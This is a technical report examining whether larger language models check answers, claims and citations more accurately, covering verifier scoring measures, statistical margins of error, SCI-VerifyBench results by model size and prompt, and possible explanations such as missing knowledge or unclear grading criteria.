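# Do Larger Language Models Check Answers Better? Model Size, Task Knowledge and Training in Specialised Verification

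## Verification tasks, model size and how checkers are scored

A verifier is a model or program that judges whether something, such as an answer, a claim, a citation or a worked solution, is correct. Large language models are neural networks that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. They now do much of this checking because they can recognise a right answer in unfamiliar wording where a fixed rule fails. Developers often release a model in several sizes, and the larger ones generally do better on tests of knowledge and reasoning. It is less clear whether they also check better. In *SCI-Verifier*, a study of scientific answer checking, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that model size was not decisive.

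Model size matters when choosing a checker because a larger model usually needs more computation for each verdict. A verifier's mistakes also affect comparisons between models, because developers compare models by the share of responses the verifier passes. Verdicts can serve as a training signal too. Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes a stage in which a 72-billion-parameter model scored responses against reference answers, and the scores became rewards for the model in training. If a response is wrongly rewarded at that stage, the model in training becomes more likely to produce similar responses.

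### Four tasks

The difficulty of checking an answer depends on what the verifier is given. The verifier in the scientific study gets a question, a response and a reference answer accepted as correct. It only has to decide whether the response and the reference are equivalent, without solving the problem itself. This is easy when the two match word for word. It is harder when one is x² − 1 and the other is (x − 1)(x + 1), or when a chemist and a biologist would apply different rules for equivalence.

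In claim checking, the verifier works from evidence instead of a reference answer. It reads a passage and a claim, such as a news article and one sentence from a summary of it, and decides whether the passage supports the claim. The passage supplies the relevant facts, so the task is mostly careful reading. A true claim still fails if the passage does not support it.

A verifier that judges citations from memory has neither aid. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gave models bibliographic records (authors, title, venue, year) and asked whether each described a real publication. Twelve of the models had no search tool. One type of invented entry changes a word or two of a real title, such as "Attention Is All You Want" for "Attention Is All You Need", and a model that does not remember the exact title has little other evidence to judge by.

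The remaining task is to check a solution without an answer key. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) gave verifiers a problem and a model's solution to it, and used the correct answers only to score the verdicts. The verifier must look for a flaw or solve the problem again, though some problems are much easier to check than to solve. Checking a completed Sudoku, for example, only requires going over its rows, columns and boxes.

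### What "larger" means

The size of a model usually means its number of parameters, the values that training adjusts and that determine the model's output. Qwen3-8B has about eight billion. Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. A dense model uses all its parameters to process each token. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its parameters into groups called experts, and a small component called a router selects a few experts for each token. The size of such a model is therefore described by both its total parameters and its active parameters, which are those it uses for a given token.

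Models can compare very differently by total and by active parameters. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger of these two models has 116.8 billion parameters in total and 5.1 billion active, and the smaller has 20.9 billion and 3.6 billion. The larger is therefore 5.6 times the size of the smaller by the total count, but only 1.4 times by the active count. *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025), an analysis of the smaller model in deployment, notes that using only some parameters per token makes a model cheaper to run than a dense one of similar total size. All the parameters still have to fit in memory, however. The two counts can even rank models in opposite orders. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 235 billion parameters in total, far more than the dense Qwen3-32B, but it uses fewer on each token, 22 billion.

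Models that differ in size usually differ in other ways too. OpenAI used 2.1 million hours of processor time to train the larger gpt-oss model, almost ten times as much as for the smaller one. Newer models also perform better for their size. The Qwen Team found that its Qwen3 base models performed about as well as Qwen2.5 models of roughly twice the size, with the 8B model comparable to the older 14B and the 32B to the older 72B. In a table that mixes generations, what looks like an effect of size may therefore be an effect of age.

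A same-family comparison tests several sizes from one developer's series with the same prompt and settings, which removes much of this problem but not all of it. In the Qwen3 series, for example, the dense models up to 14B learned their final behaviour largely by imitating larger Qwen3 models, a method called distillation, but the 32B model did not. Moving from 14B to 32B therefore changes the training recipe as well as the size. For many closed models, even the parameter count is secret (the Qwen Team's tables leave it blank for OpenAI's o1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro), so evidence about size comes mostly from models whose weights anyone can download.

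### Prompting, training and reasoning

The simplest way to make a verifier is to prompt a model, which means writing instructions into its input without changing its parameters. The wording of the prompt matters a good deal. When Kim and colleagues tried four versions of a prompt on four models, the share of real citations that each model wrongly flagged varied by 10 to 37 percentage points across the prompts, although the ranking of the models barely changed.

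Fine-tuning continues a model's training on examples of the task, which changes its parameters. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own verdicts and receives a reward when a verdict matches the label, and training makes rewarded outputs more likely. Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned small models on short explanations written by larger models, then applied reinforcement learning with equal numbers of correct and incorrect items, so that neither label was more common and the models could not gain by favouring one.

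A verifier may also reason before its verdict, writing out intermediate steps first. These steps use extra tokens, which take time and money to generate. In the scientific study, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 110 tokens per verdict and Qwen3-235B-A22B about 4,600, a much wider gap than the one between their parameter counts. More reasoning can also offset a smaller size. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, gpt-oss-20b scored 71.5% at its highest reasoning setting, against 67.1% for gpt-oss-120b at its lowest. GPQA tests answering rather than checking, but the result shows why a size comparison needs to hold the reasoning setting fixed.

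### Scoring a verifier

Each verdict falls into one of four groups. Let *a* be the number of correct items that the verifier accepts, *b* the correct items it rejects, *c* the wrong items it accepts and *d* the wrong items it rejects. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong items that the verifier accepts, *c*/(*c* + *d*), and the false rejection rate is the share of correct items that it rejects, *b*/(*a* + *b*).

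Papers often call one of these errors a "false positive", but they disagree about which. Kim and colleagues use the term for a real citation that the verifier flags as invented, which is a false rejection. Lu and colleagues use it for a wrong solution that the verifier passes, which is a false acceptance. A verifier that rejects everything would have the worst possible false positive rate under the first definition and a perfect one under the second. To avoid confusion, this report uses "false acceptance" and "false rejection" from here on.

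Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are right. Balanced accuracy is the average of that share for correct items and that share for wrong items. Precision and recall are defined for a target class. If the target is wrong items, precision is the share of flagged items that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong items that the verifier flags. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses the counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, and runs from −1, where every verdict is wrong, to 1, where every verdict is right.

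Suppose 60 of 100 items are wrong. One verifier flags all 100. Another flags 36 of the 60 wrong items and 4 of the 40 correct ones.

| Measure | Formula | Flags everything | Selective |
|---|---|---|---|
| False acceptance rate | c / (c + d) | 0 | 0.40 |
| False rejection rate | b / (a + b) | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Accuracy | (a + d) / (a + b + c + d) | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Balanced accuracy | ½ [a / (a + b) + d / (c + d)] | 0.50 | 0.75 |
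| Precision on wrong items | d / (b + d) | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Recall on wrong items | d / (c + d) | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| F1 on wrong items | 2d / (2d + b + c) | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| MCC | (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)] | 0 (by convention) | 0.50 |

The verifier that flags everything can't tell correct items from incorrect ones, yet it has the higher F1 because F1 does not count *a*, the correct items that the verifier accepts. F1 also depends on the choice of target. With correct items as the target, the same 100 verdicts have an F1 of 0. The MCC of a constant answer is 0/0. Chicco and Jurman (2020), in *The advantages of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) over F1 score*, replaced the zero counts with a small quantity and found that the MCC tends to 0 as that quantity shrinks, which is why 0 is the usual convention.

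In the citation study, Qwen3-14B flagged 98.5% of 1,119 entries, 606 of which were invented. Its F1 was 0.703, the same to three decimals as a program would get by flagging every entry, and its MCC was 0.047. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a lower F1, 0.627, but a higher MCC, 0.473. Ranking the two by F1 would put Qwen3-14B first, even though its verdicts carry almost no information about which entries were invented.

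Precision also depends on the share of wrong items in a test. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 47.6% of the invented citations and flagged 5% of the real ones. On the benchmark, where more than half of the entries are invented, those rates give a precision of about 92%. Kim and colleagues calculated that if only 2% of citations were invented, which they consider realistic for a conference, precision would fall to about 16%. Roughly five in six flagged references would then be genuine, even though the model would be no worse at telling real citations from invented ones. Balanced accuracy does not change with the mix of items in this way, and MCC differed by at most 0.03 between the citation study's two main test sets, whose mixes are fairly similar.

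Balanced accuracy is also useful for choosing a verifier to grade other models. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) showed that if a verifier accepts a share *t* of correct answers and a share *f* of wrong ones, the measured difference between two models' accuracy is the true difference multiplied by *t* − *f*. The selective verifier above accepts 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, so a model that is right 70% of the time would score 75% and one that is right 60% of the time would score 70%, which halves the gap from ten points to five. Balanced accuracy is (*t* − *f* + 1)/2, so the verifier with the highest balanced accuracy preserves the most of the gap. The derivation assumes that the verifier errs at the same rates on both models' answers, which fails if it is more lenient towards one of them.

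Collot and colleagues simulated 100,000 choices among three verifiers. In 75% of them, choosing by balanced accuracy led to the verifier that ranked models best, compared with 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1. They drew the verifiers' error rates uniformly at random, so about half of the candidates were worse than chance. The advantage of balanced accuracy may be larger or smaller among verifiers people would seriously consider.

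Balanced accuracy gives equal weight to the rates of false acceptance and false rejection, but one error may matter more to a user. When a conference screens citations, a person has to check every flag, so false rejections take up reviewers' time. In training, a false acceptance rewards a wrong answer. Lu and colleagues wanted to pick good solutions out of many, so they based their measure of verifier gain on the precision of acceptances. When a study reports both error rates, they are more informative than any single score.

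The way missing verdicts are counted can also change a result. DeepSeek-R1 returned no usable verdict on 21.7% of one citation test set because of technical errors. It caught 80.9% of the invented entries if those cases are excluded, and 64.4% if they count as acceptances.

### How much a difference can mean

A benchmark is a sample of the items that a verifier might be given, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) sets out the standard calculation of this uncertainty. For an accuracy *p* on *n* independent items, the standard error is √[*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*], and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side. The difference between two models' scores has a larger standard error than either score, because both scores are uncertain.

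If both models take the same test, an analyst can estimate the difference in their accuracy more precisely by subtracting their scores item by item. Models tend to get the same items wrong, so some of the random variation from the choice of items cancels out. The table gives the 95% margins of error for two models with accuracies near 75%. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.5 between their item scores.

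| Items | One model's accuracy | Difference, separate scores | Difference, item by item |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ± 8.5 points | ± 12.0 points | ± 8.5 points |
| 500 | ± 3.8 points | ± 5.4 points | ± 3.8 points |
| 2,500 | ± 1.7 points | ± 2.4 points | ± 1.7 points |

The test set of Zheng and colleagues has 2,500 items, 500 in each of five subject areas. A two-point gap between two models over the whole set is therefore about as large as chance would plausibly produce, and the same gap within a single subject means little. Differences are even harder to detect in smaller groups. Kim and colleagues estimated that with 30 invented citations of one type, two verifiers would have to differ by about 36 points in the worst case for a test to detect the difference reliably.

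These margins are often too narrow. Miller found that when questions come in related groups, such as several about one passage, the correct standard error can be over three times the simple one. Verification data can easily have this structure, since one question may supply many responses to check. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that standard errors in typical language model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small.

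Scores vary by chance with the model's answers as well as with the choice of items, because most models choose their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such comparisons, points out that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Averaging several answers per item reduces this noise, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that controlled experiments can then detect differences several times smaller. Hosted models may also change between runs. In the citation study, Claude Opus 4.7 had a higher F1 than Claude Sonnet 4.6 in May 2026 but a lower one in September, when the gap was 0.3 points, well within what chance could produce.

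When margins of error are wide, a small lead for the larger model may be due to chance, and a tie doesn't prove that size makes no difference. On 500 items, a real advantage of three points could easily go undetected.

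## The scientific answer-checking benchmark behind the claim

Zheng and colleagues based their conclusion about model size on SCI-VerifyBench, a set of 2,500 items that they built because earlier tests of verifiers covered few sciences and contained many answers that were easy to check. The items are split equally among mathematics, physics, chemistry, biology and general question answering, and each has a label with the correct verdict. The general questions go well beyond science, and one published example is about who is president of the United States in the first season of a television series.

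In each subject, 350 of the responses are real and 150 are synthetic. To get the real ones, Zheng and colleagues collected more than 15,000 questions with reference answers and ran eight models on them, generating over 100,000 responses. The average response in the benchmark is about 3,000 tokens long and the average reference answer about 25, so a verifier often has to find the final answer before comparing it with the reference.

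### Equivalent answers in different forms

The synthetic responses test whether a verifier recognises a correct answer in an unfamiliar form. Zheng and colleagues chose 500 questions per subject whose answers allow rewriting, and prompted models to produce equivalent versions. Their grading instructions include this pair:

(2*x* − 7) / [(*x* + 1)(*x* − 2)]  and  3/(*x* + 1) − 1/(*x* − 2)

Putting the second expression over a common denominator gives the numerator 3(*x* − 2) − (*x* + 1) = 2*x* − 7, so the two expressions are equal. A verifier that judges by appearance or makes an algebra mistake would reject a correct answer. Equivalent answers can look different in other subjects too. A physics answer of 7.16 mm may appear as 7160 μm, and a biology answer may describe the fold of an RNA molecule as a string of dots and brackets or as a list of paired positions.

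Some of the rewritten answers are wrong. The chemistry instructions give "ice bath" and "room temperature" as sample rewritings of 80 °C, and "trace product" as a sample rewriting of an 85% yield. A model that imitates these samples will produce wrong answers along with right ones. The benchmark needs both, so this isn't a defect in itself, but it makes accurate labels very important.

The labels depend in turn on the task criterion, the rule for what counts as correct. One chemistry question gives a compound's systematic name and asks for its SMILES string, which represents the molecule as a line of text. One of the generated "equivalents" is the name itself, copied from the question. It identifies the right molecule but doesn't answer the question. The human annotators treated two answers as equivalent if one could be transformed into the other, so the name would pass. The instructions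 to the models were less clear here, because they allowed "semantic equivalence" but also counted any deviation from the reference as an error.

Five models first judged every response, and Zheng and colleagues kept only the responses on which the models disagreed. At least two people with a bachelor's degree or higher then labelled each one, and a third person settled disputes. For the final test set, the team required full agreement among the annotators and favoured items on which the annotators and the models disagreed. True and false labels are balanced, so a verifier that always gave the same verdict would score 50%.

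### Scores by size

The table gives the percentage accuracy of the general models with known parameter counts, along with their scores on two older benchmarks that Zheng and colleagues ran. VerifyBench-Hard has 1,000 items filtered for difficulty, while VerifierBench has 2,817 items from mathematics, science, general knowledge and reasoning, with no such filter. The team did not report scores for gpt-oss-120b on either.

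| Model | Total parameters (active) | SCI-VerifyBench | VerifierBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4B | 74.44 | 84.42 | 83.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8B | 74.52 | 85.55 | 84.40 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9B (3.6B) | 70.32 | 83.36 | 85.90 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 30B (3B) | 78.16 | 88.78 | 88.70 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507 | 30B (3B) | 76.96 | 90.42 | 88.60 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70B | 78.64 | 79.84 | 85.20 |
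| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 72B | 75.00 | 82.61 | 85.20 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8B (5.1B) | 81.16 | – | – |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 235B (22B) | 75.64 | 88.36 | 86.80 |

Three closed models of undisclosed size did better than all of these on SCI-VerifyBench: GPT-5 scored 84.92%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 82.20% and o4-mini 81.72%.

The Qwen3 series is the best evidence for the claim. Going from 4 billion parameters to 235 billion raised accuracy by 1.2 points, or 30 items out of 2,500. The margin of error for a difference on this many items is about two points, so chance alone could account for the whole gain. The gap between the two gpt-oss models is 10.8 points, or 271 items, which is too large to be explained by chance. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the larger gpt-oss model's higher accuracy either, since it wrote only about a fifth as many tokens per verdict as the smaller one.

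Across all nine models, the rank correlation between score and total parameters is about 0.63, which suggests a loose tendency for larger models to do better. The correlation between score and active parameters is about 0.06. Nine models are too few to distinguish either figure from chance with much confidence, and the models differ in age and training as well as size. For example, the two 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 models outscored the 235-billion-parameter one on all three benchmarks, but they are also a few months newer ("2507" stands for July 2025).

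The scores by subject are more revealing than the totals.

| Subject | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-235B-A22B | gpt-oss-20b | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 73.2 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 71.0 | 78.8 |
| Physics | 59.8 | 61.6 | 61.0 | 54.2 | 67.8 |
| Chemistry | 79.4 | 79.2 | 81.8 | 80.4 | 84.2 |
| Biology | 81.0 | 81.8 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 86.0 |
| General questions | 78.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 | 65.6 | 89.0 |

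Average accuracy in the four sciences rose from 73.4% with the smallest Qwen3 model to 76.1% with the largest, while accuracy on general questions fell by five points. These changes offset each other, leaving the overall score flat. The gain in the sciences is about as large as the margin of error for 2,000 items, and a split chosen after seeing the scores is weak evidence anyway. Still, size may bring a modest benefit in the subjects the benchmark was built to test. General questions also account for more than two fifths of the gap between the gpt-oss models. Without those questions, the gap falls from 10.8 points to 7.7.

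Size helped the Qwen3 models somewhat more on the older benchmarks. The 235-billion-parameter model beat the 4-billion-parameter one by 3.9 points on VerifierBench, with a margin of error of about 1.8 points, and by 3.4 points on VerifyBench-Hard, with a margin of about 3.1. Both gains exceed their margins of error, but they are small for a model almost sixty times as large.

### What a different prompt did

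Zheng and colleagues reran some of the models with a second prompt. Their main prompt is long and lists many kinds of acceptable rewriting, such as factoring and partial fractions. It also includes a separate verdict for responses that are incomplete, repetitive or a refusal. They adapted the second prompt from xVerify, a trained verifier. It is much shorter, allows only "correct" or "incorrect", and covers mathematical equivalence in a single line.

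| Model | SCI-VerifyBench, main prompt | SCI-VerifyBench, second prompt | VerifyBench-Hard, main prompt | VerifyBench-Hard, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.32 | 78.08 | 85.90 | 79.50 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507 | 78.16 | 76.72 | 88.70 | 75.40 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 75.64 | 77.00 | 86.80 | 81.00 |

Changing the prompt raised gpt-oss-20b's score on SCI-VerifyBench by 7.8 points, moving it from last of the three to first. That gain is more than six times the score difference between the smallest and largest Qwen3 models. The team did not report a score for gpt-oss-120b with the second prompt. If its score had stayed at 81.16%, the gap between the two gpt-oss models would have shrunk from 10.8 points to about 3.

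No prompt was consistently better. All three models lost accuracy on VerifyBench-Hard with the shorter prompt, and the largest lost the least. Zheng and colleagues concluded that general models are sensitive to the prompt because they have no built-in notion of answer equivalence and have to rely on cues in the context. They also concluded that this sensitivity tends to fall as models grow. If it does, larger models have an advantage that a comparison with a single prompt can't detect, but three general models are weak evidence for a trend. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that verifiers are also highly sensitive to the structure of the input. They tested them on extracted answers and on complete responses in *VerifyBench*, which is a separate benchmark despite its name.

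### How the choice of items affects the scores

The five models whose disagreements decided which items to keep were gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, Llama 3.3 and CompassVerifier-32B, a trained verifier. Zheng and colleagues then scored these models on the items the models had helped to select, which puts them at a disadvantage. When five models split on a true-or-false question, at least one must be wrong, so their average accuracy on such items can't exceed 80% if they give the same verdicts in the final test. This limit doesn't apply to models outside the group. The five models averaged 76.0% on SCI-VerifyBench.

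Suppose that six verifiers are each right 90% of the time and make their errors independently. Five of them judge a large pool of responses, and a researcher keeps only the items on which those five disagree. Each of the five will be right on about 76% of these items, while the sixth will still be right on 90%, so six equally good verifiers would appear to differ by 14 points. Real models tend to make the same mistakes, which makes the effect smaller, but it would still favour gpt-oss-120b over gpt-oss-20b, because only gpt-oss-20b was among the five models used to select the items. Some of the 10.8-point gap between them may therefore come from the selection.

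None of the three Qwen3 models in the size comparison was among the five models used to select items, so the filter did not penalise them directly, but it may have hidden a difference between them. The smallest of the five selecting models has 20.9 billion parameters. If all five judge an item correctly and a model with 4 billion parameters gets it wrong, that item would be evidence that size helps, but the filter removes it. The filter also removes any item that all five get wrong, including those that only a much stronger model would get right. This could explain why the Qwen3 models differ more on VerifierBench, which has no difficulty filter, but they also differ more on VerifyBench-Hard, which has one.

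### A second run and a revised version

A few months later, *CoSineVerifier* (Feng, An and colleagues, 2025) tested several of the same models on the benchmark to compare them with its own verifier. Each score is an average of three runs. The table shows these results beside the earlier ones.

| Model | SCI-VerifyBench, Zheng and colleagues | SCI-VerifyBench, Feng and colleagues | VerifyBench-Hard, Zheng and colleagues | VerifyBench-Hard, Feng and colleagues |
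|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4 | 82.0 | 83.4 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.5 | 83.9 | 84.4 | 83.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | – | 83.5 | – | 85.2 |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 75.6 | – | 86.8 | – |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B-2507 | – | 82.6 | – | 87.7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 70.3 | 85.0 | 85.9 | 84.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 78.6 | 84.8 | 85.2 | 77.2 |

The flat result for Qwen3 held up on SCI-VerifyBench, where four sizes scored within 1.9 points of one another and the largest scored lower than the 8-billion-parameter model. On VerifyBench-Hard, accuracy rose with each increase in size, by 7.4 points in total. Two teams have found that larger Qwen3 models do little or no better on one benchmark and a fair amount better on another, so the effect of size depends on the test items even within a single model family.

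Feng and colleagues measured a score for gpt-oss-20b almost 15 points higher than in the first study. This put it above every Qwen3 model and above the 81.16% that Zheng and colleagues had measured for gpt-oss-120b. Feng and colleagues did not test the larger gpt-oss model, so these figures don't show how far apart the two would have been under the same conditions. The strongest evidence in the original table that size helps therefore depends on a low score for gpt-oss-20b that has changed considerably each time someone changed the set-up.

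Part of the rise may come from changes to the benchmark. Zheng and colleagues published their study at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2026, and an online summary of that version lists different scores from those in the 2025 preprint. GPT-5 scores 88.92% in the summary, four points higher than in the preprint. Its accuracy rose from 74.6% to 89.0% in physics but fell from 89.0% to 84.8% in biology. CompassVerifier-32B rose from 78.0% to 86.2%, close to the roughly 85% that Feng and colleagues measured. The average number of tokens per verdict is unchanged for every model in the summary. This could be because the team corrected labels and rescored the old verdicts, but it may simply have reused the old token counts.

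Random label errors would make models look more alike. If a share *e* of the labels is wrong at random, every difference in accuracy shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2*e*. With 5% of labels wrong, a true gap of ten points would appear as nine, so random errors at that rate could not have hidden a large effect of size among the Qwen3 models. Errors that follow a pattern could hide a larger effect. If the old labels marked some unusual but valid answers as incorrect, the verifiers best at recognising those answers would have lost marks. The summary repeats the conclusion that scale is not decisive but gives no revised scores for the Qwen3 or gpt-oss models. All the models in both studies date from 2024 or 2025.

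### The proposed explanation

Zheng and colleagues found that larger models did not *consistently* do better, which is compatible with the gpt-oss result. They hypothesised that "verification primarily depends on prior knowledge to assess answer equivalence". Because current models are not optimised for this task, they argued, greater capacity does not lead to better verification.

"Prior knowledge" could mean facts about the subject, such as how many micrometres make a millimetre or which strings describe the same molecule. Larger models usually know more facts, so on this reading size should help at least a little. The phrase could also mean knowing which rewritings a grader should accept, which a model of any size might not learn from ordinary text. This second reading fits the remark that general models lack a notion of equivalence. But the main prompt already listed many of the acceptable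 rewritings, so a model that lacked only this knowledge was given much of it.

The study did not test the hypothesis separately. Its tables show a pattern for particular models, items and prompts, which could have several causes, including the choice of items. A direct test would check whether each model knows the fact or rule needed to judge an item, then compare its verdicts on the items where it does with those where it doesn't. Separate rates for wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted answers would also help. If general models mostly lack knowledge of equivalences, they should reject many valid answers in unfamiliar forms and accept fewer invalid ones. Zheng and colleagues reported only accuracy on SCI-VerifyBench. GPT-5 scored below 50% on the rewritten answers in mathematics and physics (below 60%, according to the summary of the later version), so these items are hard even for a strong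 model, but the score doesn't explain why.

They also trained a 4-billion-parameter verifier that scored 85.40%, eleven percentage points above Qwen3-4B. This supports the part of the hypothesis about optimisation, but training on labelled verdicts can teach a model the annotators' criterion or better reasoning habits as easily as missing knowledge.

Some of the difficulty may have little to do with knowledge. Feng and colleagues gathered about 63,000 responses on which three verifiers, each run three times, did not all agree, and used language models to sort them by type of error. The largest group, about 25%, involved calculation. A verifier can correctly identify two formulas that should give the same number and still get the arithmetic wrong. The next largest group, about 20%, involved comparing a response with its reference, such as spotting one different item in a long sequence. These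 categories are rough, because language models assigned them and some describe a fault in the response rather than in the verdict.

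## Why a larger model might check no better: three explanations

Zheng and colleagues suggested that verification depends mainly on prior knowledge, which could mean knowledge of the facts or of the task criterion. A verifier that has both can still give the wrong verdict. Suppose a chemistry question asks for the SMILES string of ethanol and the reference answer is CCO. A verifier could go wrong in three ways.

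The larger model may not know a fact it needs. The response OCC is also correct, because a SMILES string can start from either end of this molecule. A model that never learned this may treat the two strings as different molecules.

A larger model may check no better because it doesn't know the task criterion. If the question asked for a string and the response is the word "ethanol", the model may know that this is the right molecule but not whether a name counts. Knowing more chemistry wouldn't settle this, because it depends on what the test's designers wanted.

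Alternatively, the larger model's decision threshold may be misplaced. One model might rate the answer OCC as probably right but reject it because it isn't certain, while another might accept any answer that looks plausible. Both could score badly even if they are good at telling right answers from wrong ones.

These explanations predict different results when someone changes the model or its input.

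| Change | Missing facts | Missing task criterion | Misplaced threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| More parameters | Clear gain, except on facts that were rare or absent in training | Little gain, unless larger models guess the rule better | Better separation of right from wrong, but accuracy may rise, stall or fall |
| Evidence containing the facts | Large gain, and a smaller gap between model sizes | Little gain | Better separation, with part of the gain hidden |
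| Instructions stating the rule | Little gain | Large gain, mostly on unusual forms of answer | One error rate falls and the other rises, if the wording shifts the threshold |
| Training on labelled verdicts | Gain mainly on facts in the training set | Gain that carries over to new items under the same rule | Gain from few examples, with little change in which items look most likely to be right |

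A verifier may have all three problems at once, and training on labelled examples can ease all of them, so a gain from training does not show which problem was responsible. Giving the verifier evidence or instructions is more informative, because each mainly addresses one problem. None of the three explanations covers slips in reasoning, such as the arithmetic errors that Feng and colleagues found.

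### Larger models store more facts

If verifiers fail because they lack facts, larger ones should usually fail less. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much knowledge models can store. They trained models with 1 million to 500 million parameters from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with six attributes, such as a birth date and an employer. They then calculated from each model's errors how many bits of information it must have stored. The models stored about two bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about one bit when each appeared 100 times. The wording of a fact could vary between appearances.

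A model's size therefore limits how much it can store, and repetition in training determines how much of that capacity it uses. The number of facts in the training data is a third limit. By the paper's formulas, a set of 10 million biographies contains about 516 million bits of information, which a model with around 290 million parameters can learn almost completely. A larger model trained on the same set has little more to learn from it.

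Real training text is also much messier than these biographies. When seven eighths of the training text was junk, the models stored about 20 times less useful knowledge at 100 exposures. Putting a special token in front of the useful text cut that loss to a factor of two. Two models of equal size can therefore store very different amounts of knowledge.

Larger released models still answer factual questions much more accurately. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) tested models from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters and found that accuracy rose by about 15.9 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. For mixture-of-experts models, the total parameter count predicted accuracy better than the active count. Similarly, in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments, a dense model stored only 1.3 times as much knowledge as a 32-expert model of the same total size, although the 32-expert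 model used under 9% of its parameters at a time.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the gain that the missing-facts explanation predicts for scientific answer checking. Qwen3-235B-A22B has 59 times as many parameters as Qwen3-4B. At 15.9 points per tenfold increase, it should answer an additional 28% or so of the questions correctly. A verifier that guesses when it lacks a fact will guess right half the time, so its accuracy on true-or-false items should rise by half as much, about 14 points. The measured gain on SCI-VerifyBench was 1.2 points. The two tests draw on different facts, and the way the benchmark's items were chosen may have hidden some of the gain, but the discrepancy is large.

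The explanation could survive if the items needed facts that no model in the comparison had. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, showed how much rarity matters. They asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics and used an automated system to check whether the references were real. In the Llama family, the share that passed every check rose from 30% at 8 billion parameters to 63% at 70 billion and 72% at 405 billion. To 16 dense models they fitted the curve

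quality = σ(α log₁₀ *P* + β log₁₀ *S* + γ),

where σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1, *P* is the number of parameters and *S* is the number of scholarly works on the topic. The estimates were α = 1.48 and β = 0.46. A tenfold larger model could therefore make up for a topic having over a thousand times fewer works. Even so, DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change but only 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with 32 works. By the fitted curve, reaching 0.90 there would take tens of trillions of parameters.

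Producing a reference from memory is harder than recognising one, so small models may be able to verify more than they can recall. Still, the result suggests that missing facts should matter most when a model judges obscure citations without a search tool. Many of the scientific items depend instead on common knowledge, such as unit conversions and algebra. If every model already knows these facts, a larger model has no advantage in knowledge, and missing facts don't explain the verifiers' errors.

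### A language the models had hardly seen

A larger model can't store what never appeared in its training data. *LLM-Based Form Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (Chargeishvili, 2026) tested models on Form, a programming language that particle physicists use for very long algebraic expressions. Without documentation, no model wrote a valid program for any of the 100 tasks. Chargeishvili took this as evidence that Form is almost absent from pretraining data.

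Fine-tuning on 4,633 examples, most of them programs that had run successfully, enabled Qwen3-8B to solve 97.7% of 664 tasks with known outputs. GLM-5.2, with 756 billion parameters, solved 75.5%, even though its prompt included part of a syntax guide and the smaller model's did not. The tasks tested writing code rather than checking it, so the result applies to verifiers only by analogy.

Missing facts would explain much of the pattern. On the 100-task set, the syntax guide raised the share of programs that ran for the untrained 8B model from 0% to 34%. For the fine-tuned model, which had already learned most of what the guide contains, the share rose only from 83% to 88%. Size still helped models that had to learn from the guide. On the 664 tasks, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, with 304 billion parameters, scored 62.3% and gpt-oss-120b scored 45.6%, although the 33-billion-parameter Gemma 4 scored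 slightly higher than gpt-oss-120b, at 47.6%.

Training also taught the model more than facts. Chargeishvili trained another version on 2,465 examples whose instructions fully specified the computation. It scored 96.1% on the 664 tasks of that kind, but only 29% of its programs ran on the more open-ended set, against 83% for the version with varied training. Both versions had learned Form's syntax, but only the one with varied training had learned to handle loosely worded requests. That version also matched the reference output more often than the best large model on the open-ended set, 18.0% against 5.6%. Chargeishvili cautioned that part of this lead may come from arbitrary conventions shared by the training examples and the reference programs. The model may therefore have learned what the test counts as correct as well as the language.

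The lead disappeared on two smaller test sets. The fine-tuned model solved 6 of 41 textbook tasks, compared with 9 for GLM-5.2, and 11 of 22 multi-step tasks, compared with 13 for the newer GLM-5.3. These differences could easily be due to chance. Three of the large models solved 7 to 9 of the multi-step tasks without documentation, so they evidently knew some Form. Chargeishvili built both the model and most of the tests, so the tests may have favoured the model.

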